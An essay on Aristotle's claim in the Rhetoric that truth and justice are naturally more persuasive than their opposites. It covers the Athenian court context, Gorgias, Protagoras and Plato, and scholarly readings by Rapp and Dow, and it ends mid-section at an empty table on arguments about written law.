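# Aristotle's claim that truth and justice are naturally more persuasive than their opposites

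## What did Aristotle claim, and whom was he answering?

The *Rhetoric*, by the Greek philosopher Aristotle (384–322 BC), is a treatise on the speeches that Greek citizens made in law courts, in political assemblies and at ceremonies, and on what makes an audience believe them. In the first chapter Aristotle explains why the study of persuasion is useful. One of his reasons is that true and just things are by nature stronger than their opposites, so that when they lose, the people who spoke for them are at fault. If he is right, there is a truth advantage, meaning that a speaker persuades better when arguing for a true claim than for a false one, other things being equal.

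Aristotle's surroundings gave him reasons to defend the usefulness of rhetoric. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), the core of the first two books of the *Rhetoric* is probably early work from his first stay in Athens, when he belonged to his teacher Plato's Academy. Plato had attacked rhetoric as a way of winning over crowds without knowing anything, and some of Aristotle's listeners probably shared his suspicion.

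### Courts and assemblies in Athens

Bers and Lanni, in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*, explain that amateurs ran the Athenian courts, with no public prosecutors, no police to investigate crimes and no professional judges. A citizen who went to court delivered his own speech, sometimes one he had bought from a speechwriter. The smallest jury had 201 members, and some important cases went before 1,001, 1,501 or 2,001. Jurors were male citizens aged thirty or older, and a lottery assigned them to cases from a yearly panel of 6,000.

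A water-clock limited the speeches. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, a work attributed to Aristotle, each side in a private suit over more than 5,000 drachmas had ten gallons of water for its first speech and three for its second. In a suit over less than 1,000 drachmas, each side had five and two. Where the penalty could be death or exile, the two parties shared a measured day equally. After the speeches, each juror took two bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem for the plaintiff and one with a solid stem for the defendant. He dropped the ballot he wanted counted into one urn and the other into a second urn, covering the stems with his fingers so that nobody could see his choice.

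Jurors voted right after the last speech, without formal deliberation and without a judge to sum up or explain the law. Litigants in private cases swore to keep to the point, but the presiding magistrate, a layman chosen by lot, did not interrupt a speaker who strayed. There was no appeal. Rossetti (2023), in *Antilogies in Ancient Athens*, knows of no evidence that jurors received basic information from anyone except the prosecutor and the defendant. That may overstate their isolation a little, since Bers and Lanni note that jurors heckled freely and that litigants sometimes urged them to rely on what they already knew about the parties. But a juror's main evidence was two opposed speeches, and he had to decide which to believe.

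The assembly worked in a similar way on a larger scale. Citizens listened to speakers and voted on almost everything the state did, including war and peace. Aristotle trusted this audience more than he trusted juries. In the *Rhetoric*, he argues that people in the assembly are deciding about their own interests and so are on their guard against irrelevant talk. Jurors are deciding about somebody else's affairs, and they tend to "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them". He also says that friendship, hatred and self-interest often cloud a juror's view of the truth, and he wants the laws to leave as little as possible to the juror's discretion. He makes these points shortly before claiming that truth is naturally stronger, so he did not mean by that claim that Athenian juries were reliable.

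### Gorgias, Protagoras and Plato

In the chapter, Aristotle openly attacks the writers of rhetorical handbooks, who taught speakers how to slander an opponent and stir up anger and pity. Older and more interesting positions lay behind the handbooks.

Gorgias of Leontini (about 485–380 BC) was a celebrated travelling teacher of public speaking. His *Encomium of Helen*, printed in English in Rosamond Kent Sprague's 1972 collection, is a mock defence of Helen of Troy. He argues that she left for Troy because of the gods, force, speech or love, and that she is innocent in every case. The part about speech bears on Aristotle's claim. "Speech is a powerful lord", Gorgias writes, and it acts on the soul as drugs act on the body. He reasons that words would have less hold on people if they remembered the whole past, understood the present and foresaw the future. Since they can't, they rely on opinion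 for most subjects, and opinion is "slippery and insecure". One of his examples is the court contest in which one speech, "written with art but not spoken with truth", sways a great crowd.

It is unclear how seriously Gorgias meant this. He ends by calling the speech a diversion for himself, and Rossetti criticises scholars who treat it as evidence of his real philosophical beliefs. Still, the view was in circulation. Dow (2010), in *Aristotle on the Centrality of Proof to Rhetoric*, treats Gorgias and his fellow teacher Thrasymachus as the leading representatives of the idea that speech is a kind of force that works on people whether or not it gives them good reasons. If so, there is no obvious reason why speech should have more force when it is true.

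Protagoras of Abdera (about 490–420 BC) raised a different worry. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum*, a collection of philosophers' lives from the third century AD, credits him with being the first to maintain that every question has two opposed sides and to organise debating contests. Aristotle reports, later in the *Rhetoric*, that Protagoras claimed to make the weaker argument the stronger, and adds that people were right to be indignant. The Greek word for "stronger" in that claim is *kreittō*, which Aristotle also uses when he says that the true and the just are stronger by nature. The echo seems deliberate, though he does not name Protagoras there.

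Protagoras's meaning is also open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) favours a loose reading, on which a great many questions have two sides and nothing deeper follows about the nature of truth. An example from Aristotle, which Rossetti lists under the name of the early rhetorician Tisias, illustrates the technique. A weak man on trial for assault pleads that he was unlikely to attack anybody. A strong man on the same charge pleads that he was unlikely to do it either, because he knew that everyone would suspect him. Both men can argue from likelihood, so the jury learns very little about who is guilty from hearing a plausible argument.

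Plato makes the most damaging of the three charges in his dialogue *Gorgias*. The character Gorgias boasts that he has often visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and used rhetoric alone to persuade those who had refused the doctor's pleas to accept medicine or surgery. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of public physician, the orator would win. Socrates gets him to agree that neither the orator nor the crowd he has in mind knows anything about medicine, so an ignorant speaker is more convincing to an ignorant audience than an expert is. Socrates concludes that an orator does not need to know the truth about anything and needs only a device that makes him look knowledgeable to the ignorant.

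In the bedside anecdote, the orator helps the truth, since the patient presumably ought to take the medicine and the doctor's knowledge was not enough to persuade him. Rhetoric beats knowledge only in the anecdote about the contest for the post. Plato bases his attack on that contest, while Aristotle's defence of rhetoric depends on cases like the bedside one.

### Four Greek terms

Aristotle opens the *Rhetoric* by calling rhetoric the counterpart of dialectic. Dialectic, in his usage, is the practice of arguing for or against any thesis by question and answer, starting from accepted opinions (*endoxa*). These are the opinions held by everyone, by most people, or by the wise. A speaker in court also has to start from what his listeners already accept.

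An enthymeme is a deductive argument in a speech. It is usually short, because the audience can fill in what it already knows. Aristotle says that to show Dorieus won a crown, a speaker need only mention that he won at the Olympic games, since everybody knows that the prize there is a crown.

The fourth term, *pistis* (plural *pisteis*), is harder to translate. Aristotle recognises three kinds that a speaker can produce through the speech itself: the speaker's apparent character, the emotions of the audience, and the argument. Many translators write "means of persuasion". Dow prefers "proper grounds for conviction", based on Aristotle's complaint against the handbook writers. Aristotle says that only *pisteis* belong to the art of rhetoric, and infers that people who teach irrelevant appeals have taught almost none of it. This inference would fail if a *pistis* were anything that persuades,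 because irrelevant appeals often persuade very well, as Aristotle knew. It works only if a *pistis* has to give the listener some good reason. Other scholars hold that Aristotle asks for less, wanting persuasion to centre on relevant argument but allowing character and emotion a supporting role.

### The argument, step by step

Scholars cite the passage as 1355a14–b7, after the page, column and line of the standard nineteenth-century Greek edition. It begins by saying that the same faculty grasps what is true and what resembles the truth, and that people, in W. Rhys Roberts's translation, "have a sufficient natural instinct for what is true" and usually reach it. This is close to a direct denial of what Gorgias wrote about slippery opinion. But Aristotle draws a modest conclusion from it about speakers, that whoever is good at hitting on the truth will also be good at hitting on accepted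 opinions. He never states that the truth wins in court *because* people have this instinct, though the two thoughts stand a few lines apart and it is natural to connect them.

He then turns to the usefulness of rhetoric and gives four reasons. The first contains the famous claim, that the true and the just "have a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites". Set out in full, the reasoning seems to be this:

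1. True things and just things are by nature stronger than their opposites.
2. So if a court decides wrongly, the true side has lost through its own advocates.
3. Such a defeat deserves blame.
4. A person who has studied rhetoric is less likely to lose in this way. (Aristotle does not state this step, but he needs it.)
5. So rhetoric is useful.

Aristotle offers no support for the premise in step 1, and the conclusion in step 2 doesn't follow from it alone. A side may be naturally stronger and still lose because the jury was angry, bored, or friendly with the other party, and Aristotle has just described such juries. To get from "stronger" to "the advocates are at fault", he has to assume that a competent speaker can normally overcome these influences.

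Step 2 also depends on the translation. The Greek has only a phrase like "through themselves", and Roberts adds "the speakers". In George Kennedy's version, quoted in the essay *What's Good*, the true and the just lose to their opposites and "this is worthy of censure", which leaves it less clear who should be ashamed.

The second reason is that even "the exactest knowledge" will not easily convince some listeners, because arguing from knowledge is teaching, and some people cannot be taught. A speaker must therefore work from notions that everybody shares, or *endoxa*. Plato's Socrates had said that nobody could instruct a mass of people about important matters in a short time, and Aristotle agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests some reasons for his agreement: untrained listeners may not be able to follow a scientific argument; a learner has to trust the teacher, and nobody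 in a lawsuit has reason to trust the opposing party; and a question such as whether to invade a neighbour may not allow exact knowledge at all. Plato takes these limits as grounds for discrediting the orator, whereas Aristotle concludes from them that the person who knows the truth needs rhetoric too.

Third, Aristotle says one must be able to argue persuasively on opposite sides of a question, in order to see how the facts stand and to answer an opponent who argues unfairly. He adds that nobody should persuade people of what is wrong. He says that dialectic and rhetoric are the only arts that draw opposite conclusions, and that they do so impartially.

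Here Aristotle asserts the truth advantage for the second time. Rhetoric can be used to argue either side, but the underlying facts do not favour both sides equally. What is true and what is better are "by their nature, practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". This point qualifies the third reason for studying rhetoric rather than adding another. If the same training equips a speaker for either side, a listener might wrongly conclude that the two sides are equally strong.

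In the first assertion, Aristotle pairs the true with the just and calls them "stronger", which sounds like a remark about which side wins. In the second, he pairs the true with the better and says that arguments for them are easier to construct and more convincing. Roberts's "practically always" translates a Greek "always" together with a phrase that means "to speak generally", so the second assertion leaves room for exceptions. Scholars disagree about what being stronger "by nature" means. Aristotle gives no argument for either assertion.

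Aristotle's fourth reason for thinking rhetoric useful is self-defence. He says it would be absurd to be ashamed of being unable to defend oneself with one's limbs but not of being unable to do so with speech, which is more distinctive of human beings. Philosophers in Athens had reason to worry about this, since a large lay jury there had sentenced Socrates to death. This reason would hold even if truth had no persuasive advantage, as would the reasons about unteachable audiences and arguing both sides. Only the first reason depends on that advantage, so Aristotle could have given up the claim and still concluded that rhetoric is useful.

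The claim is more useful to Aristotle when he answers the objection that someone who uses the power of speech unjustly can do great harm. He replies that the same is true of every good thing except virtue, especially the most useful ones, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship. Plato had given the character Gorgias almost the same excuse, that we should not blame a boxing teacher if his pupil beats his own father. By itself the reply is weak, because it shows only that rhetoric is no worse in kind than generalship, and a bad general can ruin a city. Aristotle's second statement of the claim, a few lines earlier, makes the danger look smaller, because a speaker who abuses rhetoric will usually have the harder case to argue.

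Just after this passage, Aristotle says that the function of rhetoric is to find the available means of persuasion in each case, and that this does not guarantee success. He compares rhetoric to medicine, where a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover. An advocate who makes every good argument for a true claim but loses before a hostile jury seems much like that doctor, and it is hard to see why he deserves the blame that Aristotle assigned a few sentences earlier.

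## What does "naturally stronger" mean?

English translations make Aristotle's claim look more definite than it is. Several of the Greek words have more than one sense, and how much he was claiming depends partly on which senses a reader chooses.

### The Greek words

The word for "stronger" is *kreittō*, a plural adjective that Greek writers used as the comparative of both "strong" and "good". When Thrasymachus, in Plato's *Republic*, defines justice as the advantage of the *kreittōn*, he means whoever holds power. Elsewhere the word just means "better", with no suggestion of a struggle. Aristotle's claim would be very weak in that sense, because nobody in Plato's Academy doubted that truth and justice were better than their opposites, and their being better gives no reason to study rhetoric. His verb for losing, *hēttasthai*, also supports "stronger", since it comes from *hēttōn*, "weaker",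 the usual opposite of *kreittōn*. So he is describing a contest in which the naturally stronger side ends up the weaker.

"By nature" (*phusei*) limits the claim. In the *Physics*, Aristotle says that natural things come about always or for the most part, unless something gets in the way. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he applies the same phrase, "naturally stronger", to the right hand, yet says that anyone could become ambidextrous. The *Magna Moralia*, a treatise whose authorship scholars dispute, adds that the right hand would still be naturally superior even if everyone practised throwing with the left. If the truth is stronger in this sense, it starts with an advantage that training on the other side can cancel. Nobody could then predict the winner of a particular lawsuit without knowing how well each litigant had prepared.

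The hardest phrase, which describes how the true and the just come to lose, is the preposition *dia*, "through", followed by a pronoun. With a rough breathing (a mark that shows an initial *h*), the pronoun means "themselves". With a smooth breathing, it would ordinarily mean "them". Greeks began writing these marks only after Aristotle's death, so even his own copy would not have shown which he meant. Commentators have disagreed about the phrase since the Renaissance. Some read "through themselves" and hold the people on the true side responsible. Others read "through their opposites", as Kennedy's translation does.

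The logic of the sentence favours "through themselves". Aristotle uses "so that" and "necessarily" to present the defeat as following from the natural strength of the truth. If the stronger side loses, its opponent's strength can't explain the loss, so the explanation must lie with its own advocates. If the translation is instead "through their opposites", he would be inferring from the truth's superiority that when it loses, it loses to falsehood. But that holds whichever side is stronger, so the truth's superiority would be irrelevant to the inference. A defender of this translation could answer that the inference leads to the last clause, so that the defeat is a disgrace because the truth is naturally stronger. That is possible, but it hardly explains why Aristotle wrote "necessarily".

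The choice affects how strong the claim is, because only "through themselves" implies that better speaking would normally have prevented the defeat.

### Trust in human judgement

On one reading, the truth is stronger because people are good at recognising it, so Aristotle is making a prediction about audiences. His remark a few lines earlier that people have a natural aptitude for the truth supports this reading. His verb there, *pephukasi*, shares a root with *phusis*, "nature". So when he calls the truth stronger "by nature", he may mean human nature.

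Aristotle expresses similar confidence in other works. In *Metaphysics* II.1 he says that the search for truth is hard in one way and easy in another. Nobody reaches the truth adequately, but nobody misses it altogether, and small contributions from many people add up to something considerable. He illustrates the easy side with a proverb about a door that no one could fail to hit. In *Eudemian Ethics* I.6 he says that everyone has something of his own to contribute to the truth. He thinks an argument should start from that contribution and lead people from what they say truly but unclearly to something clearer. Because this passage is about ethics, it helps to fill a gap in the *Rhetoric*, which claims that both truth and justice are naturally stronger but mentions only truth when it describes people's aptitude.

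The *Eudemian Ethics* passage also suggests why Aristotle would blame the advocates. If jurors already accept premises from which the true conclusion follows, an advocate who fails to lead them to it has wasted an advantage. This is consistent with the *Rhetoric*, where Aristotle refers readers to his *Topics*, a work on dialectic, for advice on speaking to a crowd. In the *Topics*, he recommends starting from people's own opinions and moving them away from the mistaken ones.

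Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, treats this optimism as a large part of Aristotle's case for rhetoric. A speaker who reasons from what his listeners already believe may spread their errors along with their true beliefs. Dow doubts that forming new beliefs from false premises is better than forming none. He thinks Aristotle still expected rhetoric to benefit the city because Aristotle believed that widely accepted opinions were mostly true. Good reasoning makes a set of beliefs more coherent, which will probably raise the proportion of true beliefs if most were true to begin with.

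If the claim is a prediction about trials, though, these passages support it less than they may seem to. The door in the proverb is easy to hit because it is large, and Aristotle adds that it is hard to hit the particular part one is aiming at. An Athenian juror often had to decide a small, particular question, such as which of two men struck first. A general aptitude for the truth doesn't obviously help with that when most of the evidence is what the two men say.

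### Rapp and Dow on persuasiveness

Christof Rapp, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the *Rhetoric*, agrees with Dow that Aristotle puts argument at the centre of rhetoric and expects the true side to have the easier case. They disagree about how far rhetoric is subject to a standard of good evidence, and so about what it means for the truth to be more persuasive.

Rapp holds that the art of rhetoric is neutral between the two sides of a question. Its internal end, the function that defines it, is to see what is persuasive in a given case, and both sides may have something persuasive. Defending innocent people and resisting demagogues are external ends, good uses that someone may make of the art. If Rapp is right, whatever favours the truth has to come from the case and not from the art.

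Aristotle's wording supports Rapp here, since Aristotle calls the art of rhetoric impartial and says the imbalance lies in the underlying facts. Rapp adds that it is easier to convince people of what is just and good, especially when the speaker uses Aristotle's style of rhetoric. That seems right, because a relevant argument has to draw on some fact, while slander can help a guilty defendant as much as an innocent one.

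On Dow's account, the word *pistis* itself implies a standard. A *pistis* starts from premises that the audience accepts, and anyone who accepts them would be judging well to lean towards the conclusion. Dow argues that this was close to the word's everyday sense. In *On the Soul*, for instance, Aristotle says that it is extremely difficult to get any *pistis* about the soul. He can hardly mean that it is difficult to find something people will believe, since people believe all sorts of things about the soul.

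Dow makes a similar point about *pithanon*, "persuasive", the adjective in Aristotle's second statement of the claim. Aristotle distinguishes what is persuasive from what only appears persuasive. If the word meant "effective in producing belief", the distinction would make no sense, because an argument that appears good enough to an audience will produce belief. Dow concludes that *pithanon* must mean something like "persuasive by reason".

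On this reading, the claim that true conclusions are more persuasive is close to the claim that they have better support. But Dow measures support by what the listeners accept, and listeners can have good grounds for believing something false. His example develops Aristotle's advice that a speaker praising someone should treat lucky coincidences as deliberate choices. Suppose Helen often visits sick people in hospital, but on several visits she was really there to collect a debt. A speaker who knows this cites the visits as a sign of her compassion. He deceives his listeners, yet they judge well if they conclude from what he tells them that she is compassionate.

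So Dow's reading of *pistis* does not by itself give the truth an advantage. Aristotle also has to believe that the facts usually supply better grounds for true conclusions than for false ones, and Dow thinks he does. An unscrupulous speaker can exploit popular beliefs, but in Dow's summary those same beliefs will generally give the other side "more and better opportunities" to persuade people of what is true and right.

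In *Pistis and Apodeixis*, Dow (2024) examines Aristotle's statement in the first chapter that we are convinced most of all when we take something to have been demonstrated. Rapp thinks this is about effectiveness, and means that an apparent demonstration is the best way to persuade people. Dow thinks it is about grounds, and means that we regard our beliefs as most secure when we think someone has demonstrated them.

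On Rapp's interpretation of the line, the true side would usually win, because the facts would give it better arguments and arguments would move people more than anything else does. If Dow is right, the line doesn't support the claim that arguments move people most. A speaker could then have much better arguments and still lose to an opponent the jury trusted more.

Dow's best evidence is what Aristotle writes elsewhere. In the second chapter of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that the speaker's character carries almost the most powerful *pistis*, and in Book III he says that delivery has great power. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he observes that some people are as convinced of their opinions as others are of what they know. Dow also objects that Rapp's interpretation makes Aristotle's argument fallacious. Aristotle uses the line to conclude that a *pistis* is a kind of demonstration. But even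 if demonstrations were the most effective means of persuasion, it would not follow that every means of persuasion was a kind of demonstration.

Dow also cites, less convincingly, Aristotle's remark that even the most exact knowledge will not easily persuade some audiences. Those audiences might not recognise an expert's proof as a demonstration, and the disputed line is about what people *take* to have been demonstrated. The remark about character is harder for Rapp to deal with. Dow reports that Rapp distinguishes what should matter most in an adequate conception of rhetoric from what is most effective with actual audiences, and applies that remark to the second. This removes the contradiction, but Rapp then has to concede that arguments are not always what moves a real jury most.

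### Is the first chapter an exception?

Many commentators doubt that the first chapter fits the rest of the treatise. Dow reports that they typically find an austere, moralised view of rhetoric in it and a more permissive, practical view afterwards. Some welcome the tension, and others consider it incoherent. A 1997 review of Robert Wardy's *The Birth of Rhetoric* in Bryn Mawr Classical Review describes a paradox Wardy finds in Aristotle, who calls the truth naturally stronger but also sets out deceptive methods and invalid arguments that work. The reviewer comments that it is as though the truth ought to win, but Aristotle is willing to help prevent it.

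The claim is about decisions that go wrong, which suggests that Aristotle has existing courts in mind. If the first chapter is read as an idealisation, the claim could instead describe a well-run city, where the law keeps speakers to the point. Aristotle does remark in that chapter that if all trials followed the rules of the best-governed cities, the handbook writers would have nothing left to teach. But Dow shows that the chapters are more closely connected than this reading assumes. The second chapter refers back to the first, and the opening of Book III repeats that speakers ought to fight their cases with the facts.

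A different explanation is that Aristotle may be offering no argument for the claim because his audience already accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may have been speaking to fellow philosophers who thought rhetoric beneath their dignity. Such listeners would have granted that truth and justice are stronger by nature, and he would then be using that belief to argue against their disdain for rhetoric. If the truth really is stronger, philosophers who lose in court can't blame the power of their opponents' rhetoric, and ought to learn some themselves.

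This plausibly explains why the claim appears where it does, but it doesn't settle what the claim means or show that Aristotle was insincere. He repeats the claim when he explains why a speaker should be able to argue both sides, where he could have made his point without it.

### Jurors who surrender and hearers who are corrupt

Aristotle's low opinion of audiences causes difficulties for several of these readings. In the first chapter, for example, he describes jurors who listen for pleasure and surrender to the litigants instead of judging. Because this remark is in the first chapter itself, separating that chapter from the others can't remove the tension for the idealising interpretation.

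The other hard passage comes at the start of Book III, where Aristotle discusses delivery, meaning the volume, pitch and rhythm of the voice. He says that performers who attend to these usually win the prizes in dramatic contests, and that actors now count for more than poets. The same happens in political contests, because of defects in political life. Fairness requires a speaker to use only the facts, he says, and everything beyond proof should be superfluous, but other things have great power because the hearers are corrupt. He is a little more sympathetic to style, since wording affects clarity, but he notes that nobody teaches geometry in fine language.

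This passage is relevant even if Book III was once a separate work, because Aristotle wrote both works and the remark about corrupt hearers agrees with what he says about jurors in Book I. Book III may have been separate because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an ancient catalogue lists only two books of the *Rhetoric*, along with two on style, and the first two books don't mention a third until the last sentence of Book II.

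The two passages do not strictly contradict a prediction that the truth wins most trials, since Aristotle never says how many jurors surrender or how many hearers are corrupt. But anyone who made that prediction would have to explain why Aristotle thought the problem serious enough to need strict laws. Trust in human cognition is easier to defend as a view about what people believe than as a prediction of how they vote. Dow points out that Aristotle's disdain for audiences is compatible with his view that commonly accepted premises tend to be true. A juror may have mostly sensible beliefs and still vote for the litigant he enjoyed listening to.

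Rapp can accommodate such jurors more easily. He counts bias, partisanship, stubbornness and corruption among the things that the art of rhetoric cannot change. He also infers from the juror passage that rhetoric must at least aim at a real judgement about the question before the court. Jurors who surrender vote without making such a judgement. Their votes are arguably no evidence about whether the truth is more persuasive, because these jurors have not weighed the two cases.

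Aristotle's vocabulary complicates this solution. In the remark about jurors, his word for "judging" is the verb *krinein*. When he says that the truth loses if decisions do not turn out as they should, his word for "decisions" is *krisis*, the noun formed from that verb. So he seems willing to count a bad decision as a judgement of some sort. And if the truth can lose because jurors are not listening properly, its advocates are not always to blame.

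Dow faces a similar problem. On his account, a speaker who gives jurors nothing but irrelevant pleasure is not practising rhetoric, so the speaker's success doesn't count against the view that rhetoric favours the truth. That may be a reasonable way to define the art, but such a speaker can still defeat an honest litigant.

Delivery is different, because anyone can learn it. A good voice helps an honest speaker as much as a dishonest one, and Aristotle later spends a dozen chapters on style. An advocate for the truth who knows what his hearers are like but neglects how he speaks is partly responsible for the result. So the passage about corrupt hearers fits quite well with the idea that true and just things lose because of their own advocates, provided the hearers are still open to argument when both sides speak well.

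### Does "deserves to convince" make the claim trivial?

Dow's interpretation of *pistis* suggests a reading of the claim that wrong verdicts could not refute. Perhaps Aristotle means that true conclusions better *deserve* to convince people, whether or not they do.

The claim risks becoming empty. If a conclusion deserves belief simply because it is true, Aristotle is saying only that true conclusions are true and false ones are not. That couldn't help him defend rhetoric. It also wouldn't explain why the advocates are at fault, since a claim that deserved to win might lose entirely because of the jury.

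If a conclusion deserves belief when the available evidence supports it, the claim is that evidence generally favours the truth. This is a substantive claim about the world, and it could be false for some kinds of question, because evidence can mislead. Somebody may have left an innocent man's cloak at the scene of a crime, and a jury that considered the cloak carefully would have good grounds for convicting him. Dow attributes roughly this view of evidence to Aristotle and calls it "not implausibl[e]". But on this reading, the claim is mostly about which arguments are available to each side, and "deserving" adds little.

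### Four versions of the claim

These disagreements leave four versions of Aristotle's claim, which call for different kinds of evidence:

- On the outcome version, the true side wins more often than not in actual contests.
- On the equal-skill version, the true side wins more often when the two speakers are equally able.
- On the materials version, more and better arguments are available for the true side, whoever wins.
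- On the normative version, true claims better deserve to convince, whether or not they do.

The equal-skill version can be true when the outcome version is false. Suppose the true side wins six trials in ten when the speakers are equally good, but only three in ten when the false side has the better speaker. If half of all trials are of each kind, the true side wins 45 in every 100. The materials version could also be true when the equal-skill version is false, if the jurors paid so little attention to arguments that having better ones made no difference.

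The text best supports the materials version. When Aristotle asserts the truth advantage a second time, he uses the word *eusullogistotera*, which Roberts translates as "easier to prove" but which more literally means "easier to reach by deductive reasoning". That describes the material available to a speaker, and neither the surrendering jurors nor the corrupt hearers count against it. Aristotle does add that true and better things are also *pithanōtera*, "more persuasive". If Dow is right about that word, it also concerns the quality of the grounds. If it simply means "more effective", Aristotle is also making a claim about audiences.

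His first statement requires the equal-skill version, not just the materials version. If the true side loses because of its own advocates, then advocates as good as their opponents should normally have won. Aristotle can derive the equal-skill version from the materials version by assuming that audiences pay enough attention to arguments for the better ones to decide an otherwise even contest. He never defends this assumption, and his own description of Athenian jurors is a reason to doubt it. The outcome version has the weakest support, because it would also require the true side to have speakers good enough to win most of the time, and Aristotle recommends rhetoric partly because he thinks the true side often lacks such speakers.

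## Why must a speaker be able to argue both sides?

If Aristotle's claim is about equally skilled speakers, its meaning depends largely on what skill he has in mind. Part of that skill is the ability to argue either side of a question, which Aristotle recommends because it helps a speaker see the facts and answer unfair opponents.

Aristotle says that nobody should persuade people of *phaula* (things that are bad or base). This seems to be an ethical rule from outside rhetoric, since the art itself is impartial. It restricts what a speaker does to a real audience, not what he argues for practice. It is less clear what Aristotle would think of speakers who must defend an assigned side in earnest, as hired advocates do and AI systems do in some debate experiments.

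### Arguing with oneself

For Aristotle, rehearsing a case one rejects can help one find the truth. In *Topics* I.2, he lists the uses of dialectic, which include mental training, chance conversations and the philosophical sciences. In the sciences, he says, someone who can raise difficulties on both sides of a subject will more easily detect truth and error on each point. Dialectic also helps people examine the first principles of a science, which they have to discuss through accepted opinions because nobody can argue for them from within the science.

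In *Topics* VIII.14, Aristotle describes how to practice this. For any proposition, one should look for arguments for and against, and then immediately for the solution to each. A person with no partner should argue with himself. He should also set arguments about the same thesis side by side.

One of the drills is called conversion. The student takes a valid argument, replaces the conclusion with its opposite, and keeps all the premises except one. That remaining premise must then be false. Suppose a defendant argues as follows:

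1. Nobody who expects to be the first suspect commits an assault.
2. I expected to be the first suspect.
3. So I did not commit the assault.

If the defendant committed the assault and expected to be suspected, then premise 1 is false. An accuser can't learn from the drill who hit whom, but he can learn that the defence depends on premise 1, which he might otherwise have left unchallenged, and that he should look for cautious men who committed assaults anyway.

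This help has limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotelian dialectic examines particular claims or tests whether a set of propositions is consistent, and Aristotle distinguishes this from proving that a proposition is true. In VIII.14 he says that once someone can see what follows from each of two hypotheses, he still has to choose the right one. That takes natural ability, which Aristotle describes as simply the power to choose the true and shun the false.

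Although the *Rhetoric* credits people in general with a sufficient instinct for truth, the ability Aristotle describes in the *Topics* sounds like a gift that only some people have, so the two fit together a little awkwardly. If it is such a gift, arguing both sides may help a gifted speaker preparing his case more than it helps the jurors who hear it. But a good refutation can give jurors some of the same benefit. At the end of *Rhetoric* II.23, Aristotle says that refutations are better regarded than arguments that only prove a point. A refutation sets two opposing arguments side by side in a small space, which makes both clearer to the audience.

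It also matters whether finding the truth and refuting an opponent are the same skill. In *Dialectic, Persuasion and Science in Aristotle*, Dow argues that dialectic is more unified than the three or four seemingly unrelated purposes in *Topics* I.2 suggest. If he is right, training for court may also make a speaker a better judge of his own case. If the skills are separate, he could become excellent at refutation without getting better at noticing when he is wrong.

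### Counter-arguments and objections

In *Rhetoric* II.25, Aristotle says that a speaker can refute an argument either with an objection or with a counter-argument, which reaches the opposite conclusion. Speakers can build a counter-argument from the same kinds of material as the original argument, because they argue from ordinary opinions, which often contradict each other.

A speaker raises an objection by stating a single accepted opinion which shows that his opponent has reasoned badly or assumed something false. If the opponent says that love is always good, the speaker can attack the statement directly by mentioning an incestuous love. If the opponent says that people always hate those who treat them badly, the speaker can reply with a similar case, that people do not always love those who treat them well. He can also use a contrary case, answering the claim that a good man helps all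 his friends by saying that a bad man does not harm all of his. Finally, he can cite an authority. If someone asks for leniency towards drunken offenders because they didn't know what they were doing, he can point out that the lawgiver Pittacus set especially severe penalties for them.

Aristotle then admits that the truth can be hard to defend. Most arguments in court are about what usually happens, so an opponent can always find an exception. The exception proves that the conclusion isn't certain, but the accuser claimed only that it was likely. Aristotle calls this refutation spurious, and says that it gives defendants an advantage because accusers rely on probabilities. It misleads jurors, who conclude either that the accuser's case is improbable or that they must not decide it. He thinks they should consider what is likely as well as what must be true.

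To genuinely refute the accuser, the defendant has to cite something that happens more often than what the accuser relies on, or that fits the case more exactly, and ideally both. Only arguments from infallible signs can't be refuted. For example, if someone argues that a woman has recently given birth because she has milk, an opponent can only deny that she has milk.

This helps explain what the materials version of Aristotle's claim requires. Both sides can nearly always reply, but one reply may be good and the other bad. A guilty defendant can always point out that not every man with a motive commits murder, but he may have no more likely account of the death. If the jury can't tell a genuine refutation from a spurious one, though, the accuser has to explain the difference, so he must understand it himself.

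### The strong man's defence

In II.24, Aristotle's example of such a sham is the defense of a strong man accused of assault. The man claims, as a weak man would, that he was unlikely to do it, but his only reason is that people would suspect him. Aristotle says that a handbook by Corax, an early teacher of rhetoric, consisted of this line of argument.

Aristotle objects to the strong man's use of the word "unlikely", not to whether he is lying or guilty. The weak man's plea is genuine, because weak men seldom start fights. The strong man's plea holds only with a qualification, that a strong man who expects suspicion is less likely to attack than he would otherwise be. He leaves the qualification out, so he sounds as unlikely a culprit as the weak man. Aristotle compares this with the quibble that what is not *is*, because it is what-is-not. He also quotes the poet Agathon, who suggested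 that improbable things will probably happen.

Suppose that in some kind of quarrel, 5 in 100 weak men strike their enemy and 20 in 100 strong men do. Fear of suspicion may have held some of the strong men back, and without it the figure might have been 30. But nearly every strong man can foresee suspicion, so the figure of 20 already includes its effect. The plea therefore gives the jury no reason to put the chance that a strong man struck his enemy below 20 in 100, let alone at 5.

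The argument would be stronger if this strong man had a special reason for caution, such as knowing that the victim's family was having him watched. So the speaker's fault is omitting the qualification. A speaker who stated it openly would make a fair but weak point.

Aristotle uses this sort of argument to illustrate what Protagoras claimed to do, which was to make the weaker argument the stronger. On Aristotle's analysis, the strong man's plea does less to support his innocence than the weak man's plea does, but the omission makes the two look equal.

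He adds that such arguments have a place in no art except rhetoric and eristic, which is arguing merely to win. This is a strange admission from a defender of rhetoric, though he has already said in the first chapter that the same art discerns both real and apparent means of persuasion. In *On Sophistical Refutations*, he likewise compares sham reasoning to people who look vigorous only because they have puffed themselves up. A speaker has to study sham arguments to recognise them. An accuser who has practised the strong man's defence can tell the jury that any strong man could say the same thing, while one who hasn't may only repeat that the defendant is strong.

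### For and against the written law

*Rhetoric* I.15 is harder to reconcile with the rule against persuading people of what is base. Aristotle advises speakers there on how to argue about written laws, and his advice depends on whether the law helps their case. If it doesn't, they should appeal to fairness and to universal law, the natural law that he thinks everyone recognises to some extent. If it does, they should insist on the written law. Mirhady (1990), in *Aristotle on the Rhetoric of Law*, shows that the arguments form five matching pairs:

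| When the written law hurts the speaker's case | When the written law helps it |
|---|---|
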